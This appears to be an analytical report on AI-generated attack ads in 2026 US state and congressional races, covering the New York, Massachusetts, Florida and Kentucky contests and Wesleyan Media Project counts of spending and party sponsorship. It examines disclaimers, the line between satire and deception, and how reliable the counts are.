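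In one of the mildest ads, an AI-generated Tooth Fairy struggles to find cash for children and complains that she "can't afford to be the Tooth Fairy in Kathy Hochul's New York." Blakeman's campaign released it on October 14, judging by the number in the X link that Solender gives. As Solender describes the ad, it names Hochul but does not depict her. Its message, that New York has become too expensive, is an ordinary political opinion, and the campaign could have filmed the same joke with a costumed actor.

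The campaign's "truthful" ad, dated to July 7 by the same method, is harder to classify. It begins with the on-screen text "We asked AI what a truthful Kathy Hochul ad would look like." An AI-generated Hochul then attends an upscale dinner and, in another scene, stands outside a police precinct while a man asks her, "Want some crack?"

Cruz's New York Post article *Bruce Blakeman has defiant message for Dems angry about his AI ads* (2026) describes what seems to be the same ad. In its account, Hochul receives endorsements from illegal migrants, lobbyists and a drug dealer named "White Boy Rej", whom she calls a "nice young man".

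The opening text discloses the use of AI, and Solender mentions no other disclaimer on the ad. Blakeman's campaign chose what to ask for and what to keep, but the text suggests that a neutral machine looked at Hochul's record and came up with these scenes. The crack offer is too absurd for many viewers to take literally. The dinner is more believable, because governors do attend expensive dinners and nothing in the scene shows that it is fake.

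An earlier video, which Blakeman posted in May, was a cartoon in the style of *South Park* that showed Hochul and Mamdani at an angry town hall about green energy rules. The cartoon Mamdani says, "Higher utility costs are actually a good thing because they encourage behavior change." The cartoon Hochul adds that the transition "may cause temporary hardship." AI had recreated their voices, but neither of them had said these lines, according to City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026).

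The video had no AI disclaimer when Blakeman posted it. Spanodemos said it was satire and did not need one, because New York's disclosure law exempts satire and parody. After City & State asked about it, the campaign tagged the post "Made with AI" but did not add a notice to the video itself.

Sarah Steiner, an election lawyer, told City & State that a campaign can't make something satire just by calling it that. She thought an average viewer could reasonably think the voices were real recordings set to animation. Her argument is persuasive because the lines are bland, and a politician defending an energy policy might well warn of "temporary hardship".

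The campaign used disclaimers inconsistently. Many of its videos ended with one, according to Newsday, but a June 13 video of Blakeman and Hochul playing basketball at a Knicks game did not. The campaign did not explain the difference. Solender reports that super PACs allied with Blakeman also used AI against Hochul and disclosed it inconsistently, but does not name the groups or describe their ads.

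On August 10 Jay Jacobs, the state Democratic Party chairman, filed a complaint with the state Board of Elections about the undisclosed ads. He accused Blakeman of misleading voters about what Hochul had said and done, and of paying for the ads partly with public matching funds, the taxpayer money that New York gives candidates to match small donations. Campaigning in Queens the same day, Blakeman replied, "Everybody knows it's AI, and it's funny", and told the Democrats to "get a life".

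That reply is convincing for the Tooth Fairy but less so for the *South Park* video, because viewers can know that a computer drew the characters and still believe the politicians spoke the lines.

Blakeman used the format again in a 43-second spoof of a drug commercial that showed Hochul and Mamdani gardening and riding bicycles together. In the accompanying post, he said they were treating the cost of living with "delusion pills", according to 404 Media's *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*.

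Hochul's campaign, which did not use AI-generated figures in its own ads, accused Blakeman of "straight up lying". Its spokesperson, Ryan Radulovacki, then cited Blakeman's record on property taxes, crime and an armed civilian force in Nassau County, and said that "he did all that in real life."

Peter Loge, who studies the ethics of political communication at George Washington University, told Newsday that trailing candidates such as Blakeman may be more willing to try AI because "they've got nothing to lose." They also tend to have less money for filmed ads. Loge called this a guess, but it fits Stacy Garrity's campaign in Pennsylvania.

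Hochul won a second full term on November 3, "easily defeating" Blakeman (Campbell, Wuthmann and Kim, 2026, *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman*). The Associated Press called the race at 9 p.m.

### Massachusetts: a radio ad in Maura Healey's voice

Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts, a Democrat, announced her campaign for a second term on January 20, 2026. The same day, Brian Shortsleeve, one of three Republicans hoping to run against her, posted a fake radio ad on Instagram in which an AI-generated copy of her voice announces her campaign.

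The synthetic Healey says she is "proud to announce" that she is running for re-election and pleased with how much she has accomplished, then lists failures. She says Massachusetts has some of the country's highest electricity rates because of "excessive fees to fund my climate agenda". She also says that it is the second most expensive state to retire in, that more than 5,000 employers have closed and that it ranks last in job growth, and she cites the number of U-Haul customers leaving the state.

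WBUR's *Republican candidate for Mass. governor uses AI-assisted ad in unregulated landscape* (2026) quotes much of the script. Shortsleeve's campaign confirmed to reporters that it had used AI but did not disclose this in the ad.

The campaign relied on the caption to explain the joke. It said this was how one of Healey's ads might sound "if she was honest." Shortsleeve's spokesperson, Holly Robichaud, called the ad a parody but said there was "nothing funny or fake about its substance." Her defense covers the statistics, which listeners could look up, but not Healey's supposed admission that her own fees had raised electricity prices, which Shortsleeve's campaign wrote.

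Journalists disagreed about how easily listeners could tell the voice was fake. NHPR's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* (2026) described "an almost imperceptible robotic tinge" in the voice, while Deehan (2026), in *AI-generated attack ads are already slopping up Mass. races*, found it "pretty obviously artificial". Given this disagreement, a campaign can't safely assume that voters will recognize a fake voice.

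Listeners can recognize the satire more reliably from the words than from the voice, since no governor would open a campaign by boasting of closed businesses. But someone who heard only the first sentence would have heard a believable announcement on the day Healey really made one. The caption might also be lost if someone copied the audio and shared it elsewhere.

Healey's campaign referred questions to the state Democratic Party. Its chairman, Steve Kerrigan, said Shortsleeve had to "create alternative realities to pretend he has any shot in this race." In the replies that WBUR and NHPR quoted, neither the campaign nor Kerrigan disputed the statistics. State Senator Barry Finegold, who co-chairs the legislature's technology committee, warned that such content would become "a part of campaigns" if lawmakers did not stop it (Jonas, 2026, *AI attack ads are hitting Massachusetts political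 campaigns*).

Three months before the radio ad, in October 2025, a super PAC supporting Shortsleeve published a doctored picture of Healey in a sombrero, with text attacking her spending on migrant shelters. The picture was cruder and more insulting than the radio ad but less likely to fool anyone. WBUR's *The Republican race to challenge Gov. Healey is heating up* (2025) reported that Shortsleeve quickly distanced himself from it, which was a more cautious response than he gave to the radio ad.

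Shortsleeve lost the September 1 primary to Mike Minogue, a former medical device executive, by more than 50 points, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Minogue to face Maura Healey in Massachusetts governor's race* (2026). Healey beat Minogue in November. The Associated Press called that race one minute after the polls closed, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *With decisive win, Healey calls it a 'moment of hope and action'* (2026).

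### Florida: AI videos against data centers

In Florida, Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins ran for the Republican nomination against Representative Byron Donalds, whom Trump had endorsed. Collins made opposing data centers one of his main issues. Donalds was more open to them, and a pro-AI super PAC had pledged $5 million to support him, according to Jax Today (2026).

On June 2, 2026, an X account named Collins War Room, which described itself as official, posted a video about a minute long and set in 2028. In it, Donalds is governor, data centers have overrun Florida and utility bills have soared. A man in overalls comes to ask Donalds for help. "Guards, get this peasant out of my office," the AI-generated Donalds snarls, while Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cackle. The sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, who died in 2019, stands beside the governor. Collins then bursts in dressed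 like Captain America, fights off the guards and kicks Donalds in the face with a bionic version of the prosthetic leg he has worn since he was wounded in Iraq.

The Miami Herald's *'The future' of Florida campaigns has arrived, and it's created by AI* traced the video to Michael Thompson, a Republican from Winter Haven who runs a marketing company and a business selling cannabis candy. Thompson said he had not coordinated with the campaign. He had shared his work with local Republicans, and it ended up on the War Room account.

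Thompson made several other videos. "Data Center Donalds" is a music video with Lego-style figures, an idea he took partly from AI propaganda that Iranian state-linked accounts had aimed at Trump. A sequel, "Old McByron", is set to the tune of "Old MacDonald", with the chorus "AI, AI, o". Another video reworks a scene from the film *Downfall* that internet users have long given joke subtitles. In Thompson's version, Donalds replaces Hitler, and a Nazi official tells him that Collins's supporters are using AI to attack his plans for data centers.

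Like Garrity, Thompson used AI to attack data centers, and he joked about the contradiction. He told the Miami Herald that he did not oppose data centers in general but wanted them only in other states. That position is consistent, but it leaves people in those states to live with the noise, water use and power demand. Collins also had a contradiction to explain, because as a state senator he had voted for a bill that included tax incentives for data centers.

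The 2028 video had no AI disclaimer, although Florida requires one on some AI-generated political content. Asked about this, Collins's campaign said it had not created the video and saw the post as "resharing an article or favorable news media", according to Action News Jax's *AI video depicting US Rep. Byron Donalds shared by opponent's campaign*. Ron DeSantis's presidential operation had made a similar distinction about its fake Trump pictures in 2023. If the argument holds, a campaign could let volunteers make its most aggressive videos and then repost them without being held responsible. Collins's wife, his press secretary and a senior adviser all shared Thompson's work.

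Donalds's spokesperson declined to comment on the video. Donalds mentioned it in passing while presenting his AI policies in Miami. He said such things were "fine" but that people should be able to protect their "name, image and likeness."

He responded more fully to the charge about data centers. According to Brown (2026), in July he announced a bill to keep them from raising utility costs and released an ad promising that companies would not build in Florida unless they protected residents and their "pocketbooks". Other Republican candidates were attacking him on the same issue, so Thompson's videos were at most one reason for his response.

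Thompson had depicted Paul Renner, another candidate for the nomination, as a tiny figure in a birdcage on Donalds's desk. Renner called the videos "disrespectful to the voters" and complained that Collins avoided forums with his rivals. Collins did debate Renner on July 2, at an event that Donalds skipped, according to PolitiFact.

Donalds won the August primary with 47.9 percent of the vote to Collins's 25.1 percent, with 92 percent of the expected vote counted (Jordan, 2026). In the general election, he beat the Democrat, David Jolly, to become Florida's first Black governor, and led by 50.1 percent to 48.7 percent when the Associated Press called the race (Cameron and Commander, 2026). Cameron and Commander listed data centers among the issues that had shaped the race.

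### Where satire ends

For comparison, another fake video of Donalds gave no sign of being a joke. In May 2026, X users shared a clip in which he appeared to argue that members of Congress should be free to trade on inside information because he wanted a Bentley and a bigger house. Someone had altered a real television interview in which Donalds was talking about his mother. Tuquero (2026), in *Altered video of Byron Donalds arguing for insider trading in Congress*, found the earliest copy on an account with 21 followers. No campaign is known to have made the video, so it is not an attack ad in the usual sense.

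| Video or audio | Is the scene plainly impossible? | Does a real person appear? | Does that person speak invented words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth Fairy | Yes | No, Hochul is only named | No |
| Florida in 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *South Park* town hall | Yes, as a cartoon | Yes, drawn, with a cloned voice | Yes |
| "Truthful" Hochul ad | The dinner is possible; the crack offer is absurd | Yes | Yes |
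| Healey radio ad | No | Yes, by voice | Yes |
| Altered Donalds interview | No | Yes | Yes |

An impossible scene is the best protection against deception. Viewers know that Donalds did not really throw a constituent out of the governor's office, because nobody can have filmed the year 2028. But sound and picture should be judged separately, because the *South Park* video combines an obviously fake drawing with voices that are not obviously fake.

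A fake of a real person can damage that person's reputation. Invented characters are usually safer, but they can also mislead. One of Blakeman's ads shows a made-up energy executive endorsing Hochul, and a viewer could conclude that the energy industry supports her, although the drug dealer beside him makes that mistake less likely.

Five of the six examples contain invented quotes, so that alone can't separate satire from deception. It also matters whether the person might plausibly have said the words. Few people would believe that Donalds calls voters peasants. "Temporary hardship" is milder and much easier to believe, so a less outrageous script can be more deceptive.

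The test leaves out whether the underlying accusation is true. The truth of the accusation was the main problem with the Texas ad that showed Talarico singing. As Loge told City & State, "the means of deception matters less than the deception itself".

Calling something a joke afterward doesn't help much either. Chris Nelson, a conservative activist whose post of the altered Donalds interview got thousands of shares, told Tuquero that it "looks real to me." When people replied on X that it was AI, he answered, apparently sarcastically, that Donalds "would never be this honest in real life." Shortsleeve made nearly the same joke about Healey, but he put it in the caption he posted with the ad, whereas Nelson had introduced his clip as something Donalds really said.

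## Kentucky: deepfakes in a Republican primary and in a House race

In the spring of 2026, super PACs ran AI-generated ads against both candidates in a Republican primary for a US House seat in northern Kentucky. One group labeled its ad "satirical" on screen, and Bruce Blakeman and Brian Shortsleeve had defended their own ads in similar terms. In the fall, another super PAC used deepfakes against Zach Dembo, a Democrat running for the House in the Lexington area, who was far less famous than Chuck Schumer or Josh Shapiro.

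### The fight over Thomas Massie's seat

Representative Thomas Massie says he agrees with Trump more often than he disagrees, but he had repeatedly opposed him in public. In June 2025 he introduced a resolution to keep the United States out of the war between Israel and Iran. Two days later, a super PAC called MAGA KY, run by senior Trump advisers, was formed. After ordering strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, Trump called Massie a "pathetic LOSER" and promised to campaign for a challenger. The public radio station WEKU (2025) reported that MAGA KY's attack ads began 11 months before the primary, when no prominent Republican had entered the race against him.

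The challenger was Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL. He promised to fully support the president's agenda and accused Massie of siding with the "radical left", according to Michigan Public's *Endorsed by Trump, Ed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie* (2026). By May 11 the race was the most expensive House primary in US history, as Axios reported in *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* (2026).

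The ad against Gallrein came first, in early April, from the pro-Massie Kentucky 4th PAC. It shows a frightened, AI-generated Gallrein running from a Trump rally. In another scene, he flees a battlefield while Trump stays behind, shooting at enemies off-screen. The narrator describes Trump in a foxhole and says Gallrein, whom he calls "Woke Eddie", "tucked his tail and ran." The ad had no apparent AI disclaimer, according to WKMS's *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026).

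The foxhole is a metaphor for political loyalty, and few viewers would believe that Trump had fought beside Gallrein. But Gallrein was a combat veteran, so showing him running from gunfire also looks like an accusation about his military service. Walter Herd, a colonel whose statement Gallrein's spokesperson shared, took it that way. He called the ad an "insult to all veterans" and a "Disneyland AI cartoon", and wanted Massie to apologize and take it down.

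MAGA KY's ad, which was out by early May, invented a love affair for Massie. It opens with the text "Thomas Massie caught in a throuple!", meaning a romantic relationship among three people. The fake Massie dines and holds hands with the Democratic representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, then checks into a hotel with them. Some images imitate security camera footage and others tabloid photographs. Gerbo's (2026) video report for The Washington Times shows the narrator calling the affair "worse than adultery".

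White lettering at the bottom of the screen read, "This satirical ad was created with artificial intelligence." This disclaimer was more useful than Front Line Action's notice in Michigan that AI had made its ad "in whole or in part", because "satirical" at least warned viewers not to take the ad literally. But viewers still had to read it while watching what looked like a politician caught on camera.

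The affair in the ad represented Gallrein's charge that Massie had sided with the left, but the hotel lobby scene gave voters no information about Massie's record. MAGA KY could have made the charge by citing his Iran resolution, a public document, and let Republican voters decide whether it was disloyal.

### How the two sides answered

Massie responded on May 4, after a televised debate that Gallrein skipped. He called the ad "beyond the pale" and said it might backfire. "It's always the losing campaign that does the crazy crap," he said. He also called the ad an insult to older voters "who don't know that AI exists" and would think he had really gone on a date with the two women. In a separate comment, he called it "disgusting and defamatory", according to LexingtonKY.news' *Massie slams AI-generated attack ad as ‘defamatory’*, which attributed the quote to the radio station WUKY.

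Massie was saying that the ad was ridiculous and that people would believe it. Both could be true, since a viewer has to know something about Massie, or about AI, to find the scene ridiculous. Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu, who study aging and deception at the University of Florida, thought his concern about older voters had some basis, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican representative from Georgia, urged Massie to sue. She said the ad broke the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent. WKMS found it unclear whether the law applied, because the ad only implies that the three share a room. A Kentucky law also let candidates sue over election ads that used synthetic media without clearly disclosing it. The ad against Gallrein was more vulnerable to such a suit than the one against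 Massie.

Each side blamed the other candidate for an ad that an outside group had made. Herd said that Massie and "his Democrat backers" had created the battlefield scene, but Massie's campaign had not commissioned it and could not take it off the air. Gallrein could not withdraw the hotel scene either, and Mike Collins had the same problem with the salon ads in Georgia.

Voters could not readily check Herd's remark about Democratic backers either. Kentucky 4th PAC registered in mid-March and had reported no donors or spending by the Federal Election Commission's March 31 deadline. It then spent nearly $2 million on ads attacking Gallrein in about a month, and its donors were still unknown when WKMS published its report on May 5.

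MAGA KY's money was easier to trace. Much of it came from a few billionaires, including the hedge fund manager Paul Singer and the casino owner Miriam Adelson. The group had spent $4.5 million on ads attacking Massie since the previous summer. Both groups' totals cover all their attack ads, so each is only an upper limit on what the group had paid to air its deepfake by early May.

### Why Republicans used AI on each other

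Both ads accuse their target of disloyalty to Trump. In a general election, most voters can tell from the party label which candidate is on their side, but candidates in a primary share a label and often hold similar views. Loyalty is one of the few things left to fight about, and it is hard to film. The sponsors used AI to generate scenes of disloyalty, showing Massie on a date with Democrats and Gallrein abandoning the president.

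Ken Paxton had run a similar ad in Texas showing John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, but his own campaign made it, so voters who disliked it knew which candidate to blame. In Georgia's Republican primary for governor, Brad Raffensperger also used AI against members of his own party. According to Axios, his ads showed rivals shooting guns wildly into the air and fighting each other with pugil sticks, the padded poles used in military training.

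These attacks risked weakening the party's nominee in November. If Gallrein or Massie won the primary, other Republicans would want the party's voters to support him, after some had spent weeks watching AI-generated footage of him running from a battle or checking into a hotel with Democrats. Any harsh primary ad carries a similar risk, though, and the sponsors evidently thought it worth taking.

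### Gallrein's victory and Massie's explanation

Gallrein beat Massie on May 19. The following Sunday, Massie told NBC's *Meet the Press* that his opponents had spent "at least $20 million, maybe $25 million against me" and had "expanded the pool of voters" to include many who were misinformed. He partly blamed "boomers" who had fallen for AI videos, mentioning the hotel scene, according to TheWrap's *Thomas Massie Says He Lost Republican Primary Over $25 Million MAGA Campaign*.

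Massie gave this explanation after losing, and he offered no measure of how many voters the ad had fooled. His opponents' spending alone could have hurt him badly. MAGA KY put only part of its $4.5 million into the "throuple" ad, and even the full amount would have been about a fifth of what Massie said his opponents spent. Trump's opposition mattered too. PBS NewsHour's *Trump-backed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie in GOP primary* (2026) noted that a growing number of Republican lawmakers who had angered Trump in his second term were losing to challengers he supported.

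The result does not support Massie's rule about losing campaigns and "crazy crap". Both candidates had allies who used deepfakes, so the result also does not show that deepfakes win elections.

### Zach Dembo and the 6th District

The 6th District seat was open because Representative Andy Barr was running for the Senate. Trump had carried the district by 15 points, and NOTUS called it one of the Democrats' most ambitious targets.

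Ralph Alvarado, the Republican, was a doctor and former state senator whom Trump supported. He had more recently been Tennessee's health commissioner, according to the Kentucky Lantern. Voters across the state had seen his name in 2019, when he ran for lieutenant governor on Matt Bevin's losing ticket. A profile from the DCCC, the House Democrats' campaign committee, described Dembo as a farmer's son who had taught school in Mississippi, served as a Navy lawyer and become a federal prosecutor. Those jobs would not have made his face familiar to most Kentuckians.

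By mid-September both parties were taking the race seriously. A super PAC belonging to Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, was running an ad against Alvarado (Loftus, *Beshear PAC pays for attack ads in 6th District race*, 2026). Trump's allies were spending heavily on the other side (Sonka, *Trump vs. Beshear PAC ad proxy war emerges in Kentucky congressional race*, 2026).

No Going Back PAC, a new group backed by Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., sponsored the deepfakes. On September 8 it reserved $25.8 million of advertising for six Senate races and one House race, according to Raw Story's *Cryptic group dumps mystery cash on flailing GOP races* (2026). The House race was probably this one, since the group later ran ads for Alvarado. The total does not show how much the group spent in Kentucky or on ads made with AI.

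No Going Back PAC ran several ads that used AI to help Alvarado. Solender reports that one contains multiple deepfakes of Dembo, including a scene in which he stares into the camera. Solender doesn't mention an AI disclaimer on the Kentucky ads, though he notes two disclaimers in Front Line Action's Michigan ad. He gives no spending figure.

Dembo looking at a camera is the least dramatic scene in the ads that Solender describes, which also show a Bible being defaced and a game played with hateful cards. The scene can still be unfair, because viewers judge people by their faces, and a sponsor that generates a face can choose an expression that the candidate never had. Ad makers have long searched real footage for the frame in which an opponent looks worst, but with AI they can generate one instead.

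In response, Dembo told Solender that he had expected his opponents "to lie about my record", but "did not expect them to lie about my appearance." He called the use of AI for fake or misleading images "the beginning of a very dangerous path for our democracy."

In October, the small news site WinCity Voices found that another ad against Dembo had misused its reporting. The ad accused him of opposing tax cuts for working families and money for rural hospitals, and cited an article by Randy Patrick that did not support the claims. Patrick (2026), in *Misleading anti-Dembo ad misuses WinCity Voices reporting*, suspected that No Going Back PAC was behind the ad but could not confirm it. When Patrick sent Alvarado a picture of the ad, Alvarado replied, "No. Not my ad." But he defended the tax claim on the grounds that Dembo had opposed Trump's 2025 tax law.

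Patrick does not say that the ad used AI, and its false citation was arguably worse than an unflattering fake face. But the citation made the claims easy to check, whereas a generated picture of Dembo has no source to look up. Anyone could read the cited article and see that it said something else, and local Democrats posted a link to it on Facebook.

Dembo won on November 3 in what *Blue wave?* (Goodman, Starkey and colleagues, 2026) called a surprising upset. He will be the first Democrat to represent the district since 2013, according to *Capitol Chat* (Lytle, 2026). His victory was also an early test of Beshear's influence ahead of a possible presidential campaign (Touchberry, *Democrat Zach Dembo flips key Kentucky House seat*, 2026).

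### Are little-known candidates more exposed?

Dembo's case suggests that a deepfake may do more harm to a House candidate whom few voters know by sight than to a senator or governor. People who have watched Schumer on the news for years know roughly how he looks and talks, and might notice errors in a fake. Someone who first sees Dembo in an attack ad has nothing to compare the fake with, and it may become their first impression of the candidate.

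Little-known candidates may also get less help from the press. Reporters traced James Talarico's words in the Texas ads to specific speeches, posts and podcasts, but a House candidate may get only a few sentences in a national article, and local newsrooms have fewer people to check ads.

But there are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis. A deepfake of a stranger may have little effect because viewers don't care about the person in it. The "throuple" joke depended on Kentucky Republicans recognizing all three politicians, and Massie had represented his district for more than 13 years. If he was right that the ad fooled older voters, familiarity with his face did not protect them. Dembo may also have been familiar to voters by October, after weeks of heavy advertising by both sides.

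The kind of scene probably also matters. Someone who had never heard of Gallrein could still tell that Trump had not fired a rifle from a foxhole beside him. A plain shot of Dembo looking at the camera has no such clue, so an unknown candidate may be most vulnerable to fakes of ordinary scenes.

The ads could have cost Dembo votes even though he won, so his victory doesn't settle the question. Researchers could test the idea by showing voters equally realistic fakes of a well-known and a little-known politician doing the same thing. They would need to ask viewers whether they thought the footage was real and whether it changed their opinion of the politician, since viewers could easily believe a fake without changing their opinion, or the reverse.

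## How many AI-generated ads ran, who paid for them and how many said so

The best measure of how common AI-generated ads were is the Wesleyan count, a running list of known ads with the estimated spending on each. By October 11, 2026, it contained 220 ads that had run in 34 states, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). News coverage is a poor guide because reporters tend to write about the strangest ads, such as the one about Thomas Massie's imaginary affair.

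The list includes any political ad known to use AI, whether it attacks an opponent or praises its sponsor. Rogelberg notes that campaigns used AI for anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness, so deepfakes must make up only part of the list's total.

### How the count works

The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes how the project's researchers find ads made with AI. They search for ads with an AI disclaimer and follow up reports of AI use from journalists and AdImpact. Staff who watch ads and record their contents also flag any that seem to contain AI visuals, and the team must then confirm each one. An ad can be included in the project's list of AI ads even if its sponsor never admits to using AI.

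The spending figures are AdImpact's estimates and cover broadcast television, streaming services and other digital platforms. They include the full amount spent on an ad even if only a few seconds of it are AI footage, and exclude free posts, however many people watch them.

The researchers say their total is an undercount. The federal government and many states do not require sponsors to label AI, and good AI footage can pass for ordinary video. Michael Franz, a co-director of the project, said in May that his team could catch "the obvious deepfakes" but missed subtler uses (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). As an example of an obvious one, he cited an ad in the Maine governor's race that showed Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate held a pile of cash.

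*Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes a similar case from Ohio. A Republican super PAC's ad used AI to show Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate, as an unwelcome guest at a birthday party, stabbing at a half-finished sheet cake. Brown looks very lifelike, but viewers can tell from the scene that it is fake. Coders have much less evidence of AI use when an ad only adds an AI-generated crowd behind a real candidate.

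### From 33 ads to $187 million

| Date of count | Ads | Estimated spending | Average per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | $597,000 |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | $488,000 |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | $623,000 |
| After the election | – | $187 million | – |

The last figure comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short summary of an article by Loreben Tuquero for the journalism institute Poynter. Deck says the total is more than 3,000 times what was spent in the 2024 cycle, which is consistent with Wesleyan's figure of less than $50,000 for 2024.

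Between late May and early September, the number of ads grew fivefold and spending grew fourfold. Over the next five weeks, the number of ads grew by about a third and spending by about 70 percent. Spending averaged about $600,000 a day over the summer, $1.5 million a day from early September to October 11, and $2.2 million a day from then until the election. These averages are rough because each new total also includes earlier spending on ads that the researchers found late.

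The ads added to the list over the summer cost at most $460,000 each on average. Between September 4 and October 11, the list gained 56 ads and $57 million in spending, or about $1 million per new ad, though some of that money must have gone to ads already on the list. Campaigns buy the most ads in the fall, so this part of the increase reflects the time of year more than the use of AI.

Some of the best-known ads had little money behind them. Ken Paxton's campaign released its "King James" ad in September, but between September 8 and 27 Paxton spent almost nothing on advertising apart from about $800,000 coordinated with the Republican Party, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). Sponsors spent more than $112 million on ads in the Texas Senate race in those weeks, 82.5 percent of it from outside groups.

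### More ads or better detection?

The count rose partly because Wesleyan's coding staff had checked more ads. In May, they had only just begun checking ads for AI and had not caught up with those already on the air, so some of the ads researchers added by September had probably been running in the spring.

The number of ads with disclaimers can be used to estimate roughly how much of the rise in ads without them came from better detection. Researchers can find labeled ads by searching for the label, so the labeled count should depend less on how closely staff are watching. It slightly more than tripled, from about 16 in May to about 51 in September, while the unlabeled count rose from about 17 to 113. If the true number of unlabeled ads grew at the same rate as the labeled count, the unlabeled count would have reached about 54 without better detection, which would account for the other 59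 or so.

That estimate depends on a shaky assumption. Sponsors may have become less willing to label their ads as the old restraint weakened, in which case more of the increase was real. The first search for labels may also have missed some ads. But labeled ads tripled in just over three months, which is hard to explain without real growth.

The 2024 baseline is less reliable. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes how a New York University team tried to collect examples of AI in that year's political communications and found only 71. Some of these were not ads, such as the fake Biden robocall. Three of the other collections the paper examines also had fewer than 100 examples each.

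Google and Meta labeled some AI-made political ads in 2024 but left the label out of the data that researchers could download. Research assistants working with Brennen and colleagues had to check the ads one by one for a small gray line that read "digitally created". The team also asked political consultants to send in their own work, but very few did. Brennen and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say how much AI had mattered in 2024.

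Even so, missed ads can't explain most of the difference between the two election cycles. If Wesleyan had found only 1 percent of the spending on AI-generated ads in 2024, the true figure would have been at most $5 million, and the 2026 total would still be at least 37 times as large. The tools had also improved greatly since 2024. Twenty of the 33 ads in the May count had first appeared since the start of April, which Travis Ridout, another co-director of the project, called "a rapid increase".

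### The share of all campaign advertising

In May, the AI-generated ads on Wesleyan's list accounted for $19.7 million, or about 1 percent of the nearly $2 billion spent on ads in House, Senate and governors' races.

Spending on those races reached $2.98 billion by August 9, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). The September 4 total for AI-generated ads equals 2.7 percent of that amount, but the true share was lower because campaigns kept buying ads between the two dates.

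In October, AdImpact estimated spending on all political ads at more than $10 billion, according to Dale Leal. The $137 million then on Wesleyan's list was less than 1.4 percent of that. This does not necessarily mean the share had fallen since September, because AdImpact's total covers more kinds of contests, including ballot measures. In June, AdImpact had projected that ad spending for the full cycle would reach $11.6 billion. If that was right, the final $187 million was about 1.6 percent of the total.

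Wilkins (2026), in *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop*, wrongly puts the AI share much higher, at "nearly a quarter" of all spending on midterm ads. For $137 million to be a quarter, the total would have to be about $550 million, but sponsors spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks that ended on October 11.

### Republican and Democratic sponsors

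Republican candidates and groups paid for most of the AI-generated ads in every count.

| Date of count | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Democratic share of ads | Democratic share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 70% | – | 18% | – |
| September 4 | 80% | 83% | 11% | 14% |
| October 11 | 81% | 88% | 12% | At most 12% |

The remaining ads came from independent candidates and issue-advertising groups with no clear party leaning. In October, the Republican share of spending was around $120 million, according to Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026).

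Democrats were using AI more often too. Their share of the list works out to about 6 ads in May, 18 in September and 26 in October. The number of Republican ads grew from about 23 to 178 over the same months.

Deck's post-election figure, that 90 percent "of the ads" came from Republican-affiliated groups, probably refers to spending rather than the number of ads. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81 to 90 percent, Wesleyan would have had to add almost 200 ads after October 11, all Republican, which is nearly as many as it had found in the whole cycle until then. For the Republican share of spending to rise from 88 to 90 percent, Republicans would have had to account for about $48 million of the last $50 million, which is much more plausible.

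Republicans also spent more on advertising in general that fall, but the difference was far too small to explain the gap in AI-generated ads. In Senate races from September 28 to October 11, pro-Republican sponsors spent $267 million and pro-Democratic sponsors spent $196 million, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. For AI-generated ads, the ratio was at least 7 to 1.

The party figures include both candidates and outside groups. By August 9, groups had spent twice as much on ads in Senate races overall as candidates had. Senate Leadership Fund, Citizens for Sanity and No Going Back PAC all ran AI-generated ads, so groups may well have paid for much of the AI total too.

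### What Democrats made with AI

*As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that candidates used AI to improve their own image as well as to attack opponents. Several of the known Democratic examples are partly or entirely about the sponsor.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who ran for governor of New Jersey in 2025, released a largely AI-generated video of himself boxing Donald Trump. "Josh Gottheimer's been fighting for people all his life," the narrator says (Caldwell 2026, *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*). Like many of the Republican ads, the video shows a real opponent in an invented scene, though few viewers would have believed that the two men had met in a ring.

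Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York used AI to show him doing jobs from subway conductor to stockbroker, according to The Donut (2026). This is a borderline example because Cuomo, a former Democratic governor, was running as an independent by the fall of 2025, and it was a city election. His campaign also posted and then deleted the racist deepfake ad about Zohran Mamdani, which suggests that politicians with a Democratic background did not always avoid the harsher uses.

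A clearer case of a Democratic attack ad from the midterms uses AI-made people who call Representative Young Kim "as fake" as they are. Like Stacy Garrity's fake Josh Shapiro, they joke about being artificial. But they are invented people giving the sponsor's opinion of Kim, so viewers have no reason to think the words are hers.

### Explanations for the gap

Ridout attributed the gap to different attitudes toward AI. He told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new tools slowly because they worry about ethics and their own voters' reactions. He thought Republican voters were more likely to respond neutrally or favorably to an AI-generated ad because Trump and other Republican leaders had advocated building AI infrastructure.

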